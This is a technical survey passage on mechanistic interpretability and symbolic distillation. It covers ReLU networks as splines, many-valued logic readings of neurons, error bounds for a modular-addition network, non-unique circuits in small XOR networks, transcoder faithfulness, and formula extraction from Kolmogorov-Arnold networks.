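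### A ReLU network is already a spline

Each ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum when it is on and 0 when it is off. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a single affine formula, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The formula changes only where some neuron's sum crosses zero, so the network divides its input space into flat-sided regions with one affine formula each. The pieces join without gaps, so the network is a linear spline whose formulas can be computed from its weights without fitting.

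Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, write a network as a list of pairs (P₁, F₁), …, (Pₙ, Fₙ), where the regions Pᵢ cover the domain and the affine formula Fᵢ gives the network's exact output throughout Pᵢ. To compute the list, their program starts with the whole domain as one region and works through the layers. A linear layer changes only the formulas. At a ReLU layer, the program splits each region wherever a neuron's input changes sign. The method also covers convolutions and layers that take a maximum. It cannot cover x² or networks with sigmoid activations, because these functions are not affine on any interval.

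Their worked example has three inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs. They fix x₃ at 0 and let x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 3. One neuron is off throughout this square, and the lines where the other three switch on or off divide it into six regions. In the region next to (0, 0), only one neuron is on, and the outputs are 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1 and −x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur restrict their algorithm to such two-dimensional slices, where it can still take exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice. They used it to map the exact advice of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, and found a thin band of positions, behind and to the left of the plane, where the network advised a weak left turn, toward the other aircraft. A random sample of positions might have missed that band. The map covers only the slice, so it does not show what the network advises when the fixed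 inputs take other values.

The number of regions can grow very quickly. A layer of m neurons divides a plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, which is 211 for 20 neurons. With 20 inputs, the same 20 neurons can produce 2²⁰ regions, just over a million. Depth has a similar effect even with a single input. The function T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further application of T doubles the number of straight pieces, so a network that applies it 20 times has over a million pieces but needs only 40 neurons. "Apply T twenty times" describes this network completely and follows its steps. A list of the regions is equally exact, but it has over a million entries and does not show the repetition.

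Networks that work differently can also have the same list. For instance, the two earlier expressions for min(x₁, x₂) have identical lists, although an intervention distinguishes them.

If the inputs are categories, the regions turn into if-then rules. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, prove that their rules give the same prediction as the network on every input. Their example predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). With each property written as 1 or 0, its two neurons simplify to

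n₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)
n₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

and the network predicts "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ ≥ 1. The resulting rules are that red medium tomatoes and red big tomatoes are ripe, and all others are not. For a ripe tomato both neurons output 1, so we could set either one to 0 without changing the prediction. The rules contain no sign of this redundancy. They can also become very numerous, because a neuron that receives p inputs with n rules each may require nᵖ combinations.

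### Neurons that are logical connectives

The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which fitted three different formulas on binary inputs, has an exact logical reading for all inputs from 0 to 1. The reading comes from the many-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, where a statement can be partly true. The logic's main operations are:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x ⊗ y = max(0, x + y − 1), a form of AND
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), a form of OR

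The neuron computes x₁ ⊗ x₂ when both inputs are between 0 and 1. This reading fails outside that range. For example, at (2, 2) the neuron outputs 3, which is not a truth value.

By McNaughton's theorem, a function from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] has a formula in this logic exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many affine pieces with whole-number coefficients. Many ReLU networks can therefore be written both as splines and as logic formulas. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm for finding the formula, and *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) uses extensions of the logic to cover fractional coefficients.

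The algorithm writes a formula for each node, then combines the formulas into a single string by substitution. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) points out that this string loses the network's graph. The paper therefore keeps the layers and labels each node with its own formula. The labelled graph is much better for studying mechanism, because an intervention on a node of the network has an obvious counterpart in the graph.

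*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) trains networks whose neurons are easy to read in this way. Each neuron limits its output to between 0 and 1, and training pushes its weights toward −1, 0 or 1. Suppose p weights are 1, n are −1 and the rest are 0. If the bias is 1 − p, the neuron is exactly the ⊗ of the inputs with nonzero weight, with NOT applied to those of weight −1. If the bias is n, it is the ⊕ of the same terms.

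Other neurons get an approximate formula and a measured error. With weights 1, 1, 1 and bias −1, for example, a neuron fits neither case. On binary inputs it outputs 1 if at least two inputs are 1. Leandro's method splits such a neuron into a tree of two-input neurons, one candidate being (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊗ x₃, and scores each tree by

λ = exp(−average absolute error)

over a finite grid of inputs. On binary inputs this candidate is wrong in one case of eight, when only x₁ and x₂ are 1, so λ = e^(−1/8) ≈ 0.88. A λ of 1 means perfect agreement on the grid.

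Exact readings were rare in practice. Leandro reports that only one formula in experiments on six datasets needed no approximation. The training method that produced it failed to reach whole-number weights in all ten trials on a breast cancer dataset. Another method always reached them, but its neurons generally needed approximate formulas.

The exact formula, NOT (body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour), came from MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about robots. It simplifies what the network computes, which is NOT (y ⊗ y), where y is body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour. Leandro shortens y ⊗ y to y because the two are equal when y is 0 or 1. At y = 0.5, the network would output 1, while the short formula would output 0.5.

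The formula classifies 97.2% of the test robots correctly. Leandro attributes the other 2.8% to noisy labels, but MONK-3 has noise only in its training data. The benchmark's true rule makes an exception for robots with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword, which make up 12 of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%. The formula is probably an exact description of a network that never learned this exception.

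### From a circuit to a network

Translation also works in the other direction. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn a Boolean circuit from examples and then build a ReLU network from it. For two inputs with sum s, their gates are:

| Gate | ReLU version |
|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) |
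| OR | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) |
| Exclusive-or | ReLU(ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1)) |

The finished network matches the circuit on every binary input, whereas logic-gate networks may change their outputs when their soft gates become discrete. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also know which neurons form which gate, so they don't have to search for the network's mechanism.

The guarantee covers only binary inputs, and the translation assigns no logical meaning to the network's behavior on other inputs. It also applies only until someone trains the network further. If fine-tuning changed the 2 in the exclusive-or gate to 1.9, the gate would output 0.1 instead of 0 for two true inputs.

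The guarantee also does not make the circuit accurate on the task. In one experiment, the target depended on 8 of 23 input bits, and the method used 4,000 examples. The circuits averaged only 60.7% accuracy on test inputs, and the compiled networks reproduced all of the circuits' mistakes.

### A proven bound for a network that adds

An ordinary trained layer rarely has a short exact formula, but it may have a short approximate one with a proven limit on the error. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived such an approximation for the MLP of a small transformer. The transformer receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and scores every possible answer c. The correct answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 59, and the trained network gives it the highest score for all 3,481 pairs.

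Its earlier layers represent each number a as points (cos ka, sin ka) on circles, for a few frequencies k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2, scaled by cos(k(a − b)/2). The network needs twice that angle, k(a + b). Earlier researchers had run every input through the MLP and seen that it doubles the angle, but had not explained how.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has its own phase φᵢ. Apart from scale, it outputs ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)), and its effect on the score for c is that output times cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

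∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, with a width set by its weights. The MLP is doing numerical integration.

This explanation gives an error bound. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of width w centred on its phase is wrong by at most w²/2. For n evenly spaced neurons, the total error is at most 2π²/n, or about 0.2 for 100 neurons. Yip and colleagues add up the corresponding errors for the real, uneven spacing, plus a term for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. The resulting bound is calculated from the weights alone and holds for all a, b and c.

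The resulting error bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70 of the integral's average size for the network's four main frequencies. Checking every input showed actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05, so the bounds are more than ten times too large. They are still informative, because always answering zero would give a relative error of 1. The bounds would also have been useless if the phases had been bunched together, so they are evidence about how the neurons work as well as about their output.

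The bound covers only the |x|/2 part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. It also leaves out the biases and the paths that bypass the MLP, so it does not apply to the whole MLP or the whole network. Yip and colleagues list a bound with no missing terms as future work.

The missing terms affect the network's scores. If the MLP only performed integration, the scores would follow |cos(k(a − b)/2)|·cos(k(a + b − c)). This formula fits the network's scores with an R² of 0.86, while plain cos(k(a + b − c)) reaches 0.98. Someone judging by output fit would choose the plain formula, which belongs to a different algorithm where the MLP multiplies its inputs together. On the |x|/2 part alone, the integration formula fits better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the plain one. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. This wave raises the correct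 answer's score when cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero, where integration alone barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. For 82% of the main frequencies in those 100 networks, the actual errors were below 0.1. They call the method highly labour-intensive and think it will need automated tools before it has any practical use.

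## Experiments on small networks whose mechanism is known

In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can list and test every candidate explanation. They can also set the weights by hand, so they know the mechanism before they fit a surrogate. Experiments of both kinds have produced surrogates that match a network's outputs perfectly but misdescribe how the network computes them.

### How many explanations fit one network

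Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained tiny MLPs on logic gates such as exclusive-or (XOR) and searched exhaustively for explanations in two ways. The first search tests every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections, keeps those that give the right answers without the rest of the network, and then looks for formulas that describe them. The second starts with formulas that compute the gate and looks for places in the network that could hold each formula's intermediate values. It accepts a match only if the match survives interchange interventions. Both searches found several answers. Of the 56 candidate formulas of depth 3 for XOR, four mapped validly onto the same network. The interventions ruled out most of the candidates, but if only one formula can be right, they left at least three wrong ones.

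A small network shows how a formula can fail this test. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and outputs true when u = h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than 0.5, which gives XOR on binary inputs. The formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂) maps onto it, with h₁ standing for the OR and h₂ for the AND. The formula (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁) has the same truth table but does not map onto the hidden neurons. Both neurons have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so neither can stand for x₁ AND NOT x₂.

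Some ties between formulas are harmless. We could replace "AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)" with "AND (x₁ NAND x₂)", which only swaps the labels true and false on h₂. A tie is more serious when the network has two routes to the same answer. Suppose we add two neurons whose sum is

v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

and let the network output true when u + v is greater than 0.5. Either pair of neurons now computes XOR without the other.

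| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Whole network (u + v) | First pair alone (u) | Second pair alone (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 0, false | 0, false | 0, false |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 2, true | 1, true | 1, true |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, true | 1, true | 0, false |
| (0, 2) | 2, true | 0, false | 2, true |

A researcher who tested only the four binary inputs could report either pair as the mechanism, although the network uses both. Testing more inputs doesn't settle the question, because which pair looks better depends on the inputs chosen. The first pair matches the network in the middle of the square, and the second matches it at (0, 2).

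Wide networks have more room for such duplicates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), a follow-up to Méloux and colleagues' work, varied the size and training of small MLPs on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a single circuit. These results give little reason to expect the problem to fade in larger networks.

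### Tests that disagree about the winner

The pseudonymous researcher unruly abstractions looked for better tests in the 2026 post series "Which Circuit is it?". The teacher was a small MLP with two hidden layers, trained on XOR. Its neurons used tanh, a smooth function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four binary inputs. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections did not single one out, because some had the same number of connections in different places.

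Circuits 34 and 44 were among the best. Both began to disagree with the teacher when the researcher added small random noise to the inputs. Near (0, 0), circuit 44 followed the teacher's numerical output more closely, but circuit 34 matched more of the teacher's true-or-false answers. Inputs far outside the data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not distinguish the two circuits either.

That teacher had been trained on noisy inputs, so it had learned something about the space around the four binary points. A second teacher, trained with almost no noise, had learned very little about that space, and its circuits differed greatly there. Circuit 44 now performed better than circuit 47 under noise but worse far from the data. Under noise, some circuits gave the correct XOR answer more often than the teacher did, which counts against them as descriptions of the teacher.

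The next post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, tried interventions. Changing a neuron that the circuit shares with the teacher should have the same effect on both outputs. For changes within the neurons' normal range, number 34 followed the teacher a little more closely than number 44. Extreme changes made the test useless, since nearly every circuit passed, probably because tanh is almost flat at extreme values.

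Changing a neuron that the circuit leaves out should not affect the teacher's answer. Changes within the neuron's normal range barely affected it, but extreme values did, and every circuit failed this test. I would not count that heavily against the circuits as accounts of normal operation, since leaving a neuron out amounts to assuming that it stays in its usual range. But that assumption may fail on unusual inputs, so the result matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict what the teacher does on them.

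*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, transplanted a whole circuit's values from one run of the teacher into another. Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency (the transplanted values restore the original answer) and necessity (replacing them destroys it). The useful test was to transplant everything outside the circuit instead, which should neither restore nor destroy the answer. Only circuit 34 had the highest score on both counts.

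Transplants would also show the two routes in our XOR network. If we run it on (0, 1) and replace the first pair's values with those from (0, 0), u falls to 0, but v stays at 1 and the network still outputs true, so the first pair is not necessary.

Interventions still did not single out one explanation. Number 34 specifies only which neurons are involved, and several different sets of connections among them tied on every score. Its lead over number 44 also comes from one tiny network, and the transplants used only the four binary inputs.

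### A surrogate that memorizes

Unlike a circuit, which is made of the teacher's own neurons, a surrogate fitted from scratch can contain steps that the teacher does not have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a transcoder.

A transcoder is a sparse neural network, not a formula. It predicts a layer's output from the layer's input using a large set of units called features, each with its own input and output weights. Training penalizes the number of features active at once, so that a researcher has only a few to interpret on any given input.

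Olah's teacher computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per dimension:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the teacher's neurons. Olah then mixes in many copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The teacher has no special treatment for p and simply takes three absolute values. But with p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder develops a new feature:

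p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects p and outputs p. For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, then p·x is 3 at the repeated point, the ReLU gives 1, and the output is exactly right. The three ordinary features for those dimensions shift so that they are inactive on p.

The sparsity penalty causes this memorization. On p, the teacher's method needs three active features and memorizing needs one, and neither produces any error. Memorizing therefore incurs a smaller penalty each time p appears, which is often. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorized.

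Olah's measure of memorization compares how far a feature's output points along p with how far it points along any one of the three dimensions. For the feature above, the output at p is (1, 1, 1), which has length √3 ≈ 1.73 along p and 1 along each dimension, so the score is 0.73. An ordinary feature that outputs (1, 0, 0) scores zero. Olah calls the measure crude and asks readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, but the example can be checked by hand.

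### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The memorizing feature gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the teacher lowers only y₁, while the feature lowers y₁, y₂ and y₃ together. A function's Jacobian records these responses. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i with respect to input j. For the three dimensions used in p, with λ = 1,

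| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: slope of y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher: slope of y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher: slope of y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Memorizing feature: slope of each output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah proposes adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_teacher − J_surrogate‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 at a point where the output error is zero.

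Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take an enormous amount of computation. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and takes the squared length of the difference, which has the right average up to a constant. In the example, each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random. All three signs are equal in two cases out of eight, and the squared length is then 12. In the other six cases it is 4. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, which is the correct value. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes during training, can compute each such product with little computation.

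The Jacobian of a single ReLU layer is a sum over the active neurons, each of which contributes the product of its output weights and its input weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, changes the list of weights but not the Jacobian. Olah therefore regards the Jacobian as a natural standard form of the layer's parameters. In his experiment, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, but the three ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

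He also gives two reasons for caution. The first is that a transcoder can correct its Jacobian using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features contribute large slopes while barely activating, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. A penalty that more nearly counts active features makes this loophole harder to exploit. The second is superposition, the common hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. If one concept uses ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the teacher's Jacobian contains small side effects of those others. A readable surrogate should probably leave these out, and so not match the Jacobian perfectly.

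Jacobian matching still compares only outputs, so it cannot distinguish the two expressions for min(x₁, x₂), whose Jacobians are identical wherever x₁ and x₂ differ. In effect, it is an efficient way to test nearby inputs that are missing from the data.

### Transcoders and real neurons

Olah's teacher network had a handful of neurons and did not process language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a more realistic test with a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at once, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The researchers trained a transcoder on one layer with the same number of features and the same limit of eight, so it could have represented the true neurons exactly.

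The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01. But when the researchers matched each true neuron's output vector with the most similar vector in the transcoder, the cosine similarity averaged 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder may have recovered some neurons well and missed others, and missing a neuron that rarely activates adds little to the error. Even so, an error of 1% did not mean that the transcoder had found the layer's parts. Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from that output instead of from the input, did considerably worse, averaging 0.465.

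Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary language model, but Jacobians can still be compared. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and those of the layers they replace. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. The features that nearly copied a single neuron also reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

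The figure of 0.3 is weaker evidence against the transcoder than it seems, because any small set of units will miss much of a dense layer's Jacobian. In late layers, the model's own most active neurons scored about as well as the transcoder, or somewhat better, when the researchers deleted all the other neurons. The contrast between the two groups of features is stronger evidence, and retraining supports it. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting points, in most configurations most of the features that reappeared in both runs were copies of neurons. However, they tested only slopes, not interventions.

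### Turning two steps into one

An ordinary transcoder replaces one layer, so it has limited freedom to depart from the teacher's method. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders relax this constraint because each feature reads the input of one layer but can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers introduced them because several consecutive layers often strengthen the same concept, which a single cross-layer feature can represent once.

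*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with −1 for false and 1 for true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

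i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

so i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers, acting as a kind of lookup table. Four activated on the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four activated when one of the XORs was false. These features computed the value of i directly from a, b, c and d.

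A reader of this surrogate would wrongly conclude that i does not depend on e, f, g and h. In the teacher, i depends only on these four, and cutting the connection between the layers stops the teacher from giving the right answer. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer's task on the same inputs, kept the two steps, and their second-layer features took input only from e, f, g and h.

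The training objective rewards the shortcut. Activating a feature in a later layer adds to the penalty, whereas letting an already active feature write to another layer adds little or nothing. Some versions also penalize the size of the output weights, but they treat a feature's weights for all layers as one long vector. Writing with equal strength to four layers instead of one only doubles the length of that vector, because length grows with the square root of the number of layers. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one. The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead, but did not test this. One reader who had tried something similar on the Qwen 3 language model reported little change in how activity was distributed across layers.

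Signs of the same shortcut also appear in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained jointly had similar numbers across layers. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software license, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Ordinary transcoders contained features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb features changed the model's prediction to "selling", and had much the same effect on an invented license. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its explanation made the completion look like pure memorization.

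The steering results suggest that the model uses a general verb feature, which favors the ordinary transcoders. But the researchers concede that they cannot be certain which account is right without knowing the model's true computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski add indirect evidence, which they describe as preliminary, from two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model.

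### Is faithfulness just agreement everywhere?

In the online discussion of the Boolean experiment, one reader objected that a surrogate's inner steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. He asked for an input on which the cross-layer transcoder and the teacher disagree, and suggested trying values other than −1 and 1.

Such inputs are easy to find for a simple one-step lookup. One such lookup adds up four neurons of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs. The sum equals i on all 16 original inputs. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, e is 2 in the teacher, so i is 1, as if both pairs differed. The lookup gives 0, so the difference in steps does lead to a wrong prediction here.

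One of the researchers replied that this doesn't have to happen. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every input, familiar or not, but an explanation of how one works would be false for the other. The reader declined to argue about definitions and repeated that he cared only about wrong predictions.

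His standard is reasonable for someone who will only run the teacher, but too weak for someone who plans to edit it. A person who believed that i came straight from the inputs would expect to change e without affecting i. Meeting the standard also doesn't settle some of the questions people use a surrogate to answer, such as whether a model works through a calculation or recalls a stored answer.

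In practice the disagreement is smaller than it appears, because nobody can test every input. Evidence about the inner steps is one of the few grounds for expecting the distillation to match the original on untested inputs, so even a reader who cares only about outputs has reason to want it.

### From transcoders to formulas

These results about transcoders only partly apply to symbolic distillation. Both methods fit recorded inputs and outputs while rewarding simplicity, and neither objective has a term for the teacher's computational steps. But the methods measure simplicity differently, so their mistakes are likely to differ in kind.

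A transcoder's penalty depends on the features active on each input, so a feature used only for p adds no penalty on other inputs. Symbolic regression's penalty counts every node of the formula once, whether or not the node matters on a given input. For Olah's teacher, the formula |x₁| fits the first output exactly with two nodes. A special term for p would lengthen the formula without reducing the error. Symbolic regression should therefore be much less likely to add a memorized case. It is more likely to make the opposite mistake and omit a rare exception that the teacher has, since leaving it out saves nodes.

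The danger of merging steps carries over more directly, since a formula fitted to several layers at once has no obligation to pass through the values between them. On inputs of −1 and 1, the final output of the Boolean network is

i = (1 − ab)(1 − cd)/4

which has 13 nodes. Expanding the brackets gives (1 − ab − cd + abcd)/4, with 19. The two are equal for all real numbers, but only the shorter one keeps the XORs apart. Its factor (1 − ab)/2 equals e + f on the original inputs. In this case, the preference for brevity happens to preserve an intermediate value that the cross-layer transcoder lost.

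The formula still multiplies where the teacher adds and applies a threshold, and at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1 it gives 0 instead of 1. Distilling each layer separately would force the surrogate to match e, f, g and h as well as i, but the researcher would still need some inputs other than −1 and 1 to find the thresholds.

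## Formulas read from Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Researchers usually distill a KAN one edge function at a time. Node j of a layer adds up the results of the edge functions that lead into it:

yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

In the version by Liu and colleagues, each edge function has the form

φ(x) = w₁·x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w₂·Σ cₖBₖ(x)

so training adjusts two weights and the coefficients of a spline.

One of their examples is exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)). A KAN with layers of four, two, one and one nodes can compute this function in the same steps as the formula. In its first layer, four edges square their inputs and the other four are zero. The next two edges take sines, and the last takes an exponential. Anyone who plotted the functions on the seven nonzero edges could read off the formula.

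Trained KANs are rarely so tidy. Their edge functions usually only resemble named functions, and a program has to decide which ones.

### Fitting each edge separately

The usual program samples an edge function over the range of inputs it receives. It then goes through a library of named functions g, such as sin, exp and x², and fits

a·g(bx + c) + d

to the samples. The constants b and c stretch and shift the input, and a and d do the same to the output. The program keeps the g with the smallest average squared error, repeats this for every edge, and combines the results into one formula for the whole network.

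Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, call this method AutoSym and explain why its results are unstable. With four adjustable constants, one function can closely match another on a bounded range. For inputs between −1 and 1, x² and 200 − 200·cos(0.1x) differ by no more than 0.0009, but at x = 30 the first gives 900 and the second 398. Training with a different random seed may change the edge function just enough to reverse the choice between two such candidates. The search for the constants can also stop at a poor local optimum, so the program may reject the right function.

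Fitting each edge separately also doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses that edge's output. If a later edge computes exp(10u), an error of 0.01 in u changes the result by about 10%, while the same error on another edge might have little effect.

When two candidate functions fit almost equally well, some programs favor the simpler one. *KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) offers an option that multiplies each candidate's squared error by 5^Θ, where Θ is a hand-assigned complexity score. A function one point more complex than another is then chosen over it only if its squared error is less than a fifth as large. Sovrano and colleagues turned such penalties off in their experiments because a hand-assigned score could decide between close candidates for reasons unrelated to the network.

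KAN-SR finishes by refitting all the constants in the combined formula to reduce its error on the final output. Like the refitting by Cranmer and colleagues, this can make the formula match its teacher, in this case the edge functions, less closely.

### Three fits with different teachers

Work on KANs and splines involves three kinds of fit: fitting a KAN to data (training), fitting formulas to the KAN's edge functions (extraction), and, in some work, fitting splines to an already trained ordinary network, such as an MLP.

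A KAN can predict the data very well even when no short formula matches its edge functions, and short formulas can match every edge function of a KAN that predicts badly. Neither result is evidence of how an MLP trained on the same data computes its outputs, since the MLP may reach similar outputs by other steps. When a paper reports only the final formula's error on the data, that number combines the errors from training and extraction, which can partly cancel.

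The simplest spline surrogate for an ordinary network is additive:

s(x) = c + s₁(x₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ)

A KAN with a single layer and one output has a separate spline for each input, which a reader can plot. It has the same structure as the additive surrogates that Sarah Tan and colleagues (not the group that made SymTorch) proposed as explanations of neural networks.

Additive surrogates cannot represent interactions between inputs. Suppose the teacher computes x₁·x₂, and the inputs are independent with an average of zero. Because the inputs are independent, the best curve for x₁ is the teacher's average output at each value of x₁, minus its overall average. The average output at a given x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero. The same holds for x₂, so the best additive surrogate is zero everywhere, with an R² of 0. A reader would conclude that neither input matters, even though the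 two together determine the output.

The score depends on the input distribution. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best additive surrogate of the same teacher is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, and its R² is 6/7, or about 0.86. Its error is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), so it still misses the whole interaction. If the two inputs are always equal, the product is x₁², and an additive surrogate can fit it perfectly.

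A second layer removes this limit. Since x₁·x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, a KAN with two hidden nodes can compute the product exactly. A KAN could therefore be a much more accurate surrogate for an MLP than an additive model, but its nodes might not correspond to anything in the MLP.

We can test for this with the function min(x₁, x₂). A KAN can compute it as (x₁ + x₂)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2, with one hidden node for the sum and one for the difference. Two ReLU networks can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which also depend on the difference between the inputs. At (3, 1), all three give 1. If we set the difference to 0 in each and change nothing else, the ReLU networks give 3 and 1, and the KAN gives 2. The KAN therefore matches both ReLU networks on every input but mispredicts how either responds to the intervention.

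Anyone who distills an MLP into a KAN would need to run such tests before treating the KAN's nodes as steps in the MLP's computation. The KAN experiments described below don't settle whether the two correspond, because they train KANs directly on data or physical equations rather than distilling them from an MLP.

### Choosing formulas in context

Sovrano and colleagues choose each formula by its effect on the whole KAN. Their greedy method starts with the most important edge, according to a score that KAN programs already use for pruning. It replaces the edge's spline with a candidate function, trains the whole network briefly, records the loss and restores the saved network. After trying every candidate, it keeps the one with the lowest loss and moves on to the next edge. With 25 candidates and 100 training steps for each, a single edge requires 2,500 steps, compared with 200 for each ordinary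 stage of training in their experiments.

Their gated method makes most of the choices during training, much as logic-gate networks choose their gates. Each edge starts as a weighted average of all 25 functions, each with its own constants. Training adjusts the weights, and a penalty pushes most of each edge's weight onto one function. Pruning shortens the list to ten functions and later to five. The program then keeps the function with the largest weight and uses the greedy method to check it against the others still on the list.

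The test data came from ten physics formulas in SRBench, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression, with up to 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points for each. Sovrano and colleagues started from one reference configuration and changed one setting at a time: hidden-layer width, regularization strength, number of pruning rounds or random seed. They also ran AutoSym and the greedy method on FastKAN, a variant that builds its edge functions from Gaussian functions instead of B-splines.

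The largest improvement was on a formula labelled I.12.1. The median test error across the width, regularization and pruning settings was 9.49 for AutoSym and 0.0212 for the greedy method on FastKAN, a drop of 99.8%. Part of the drop came from changing the curves, since AutoSym's median error on FastKAN was 1.03. But the greedy method reduced the error by at least about 98% with either kind of curve.

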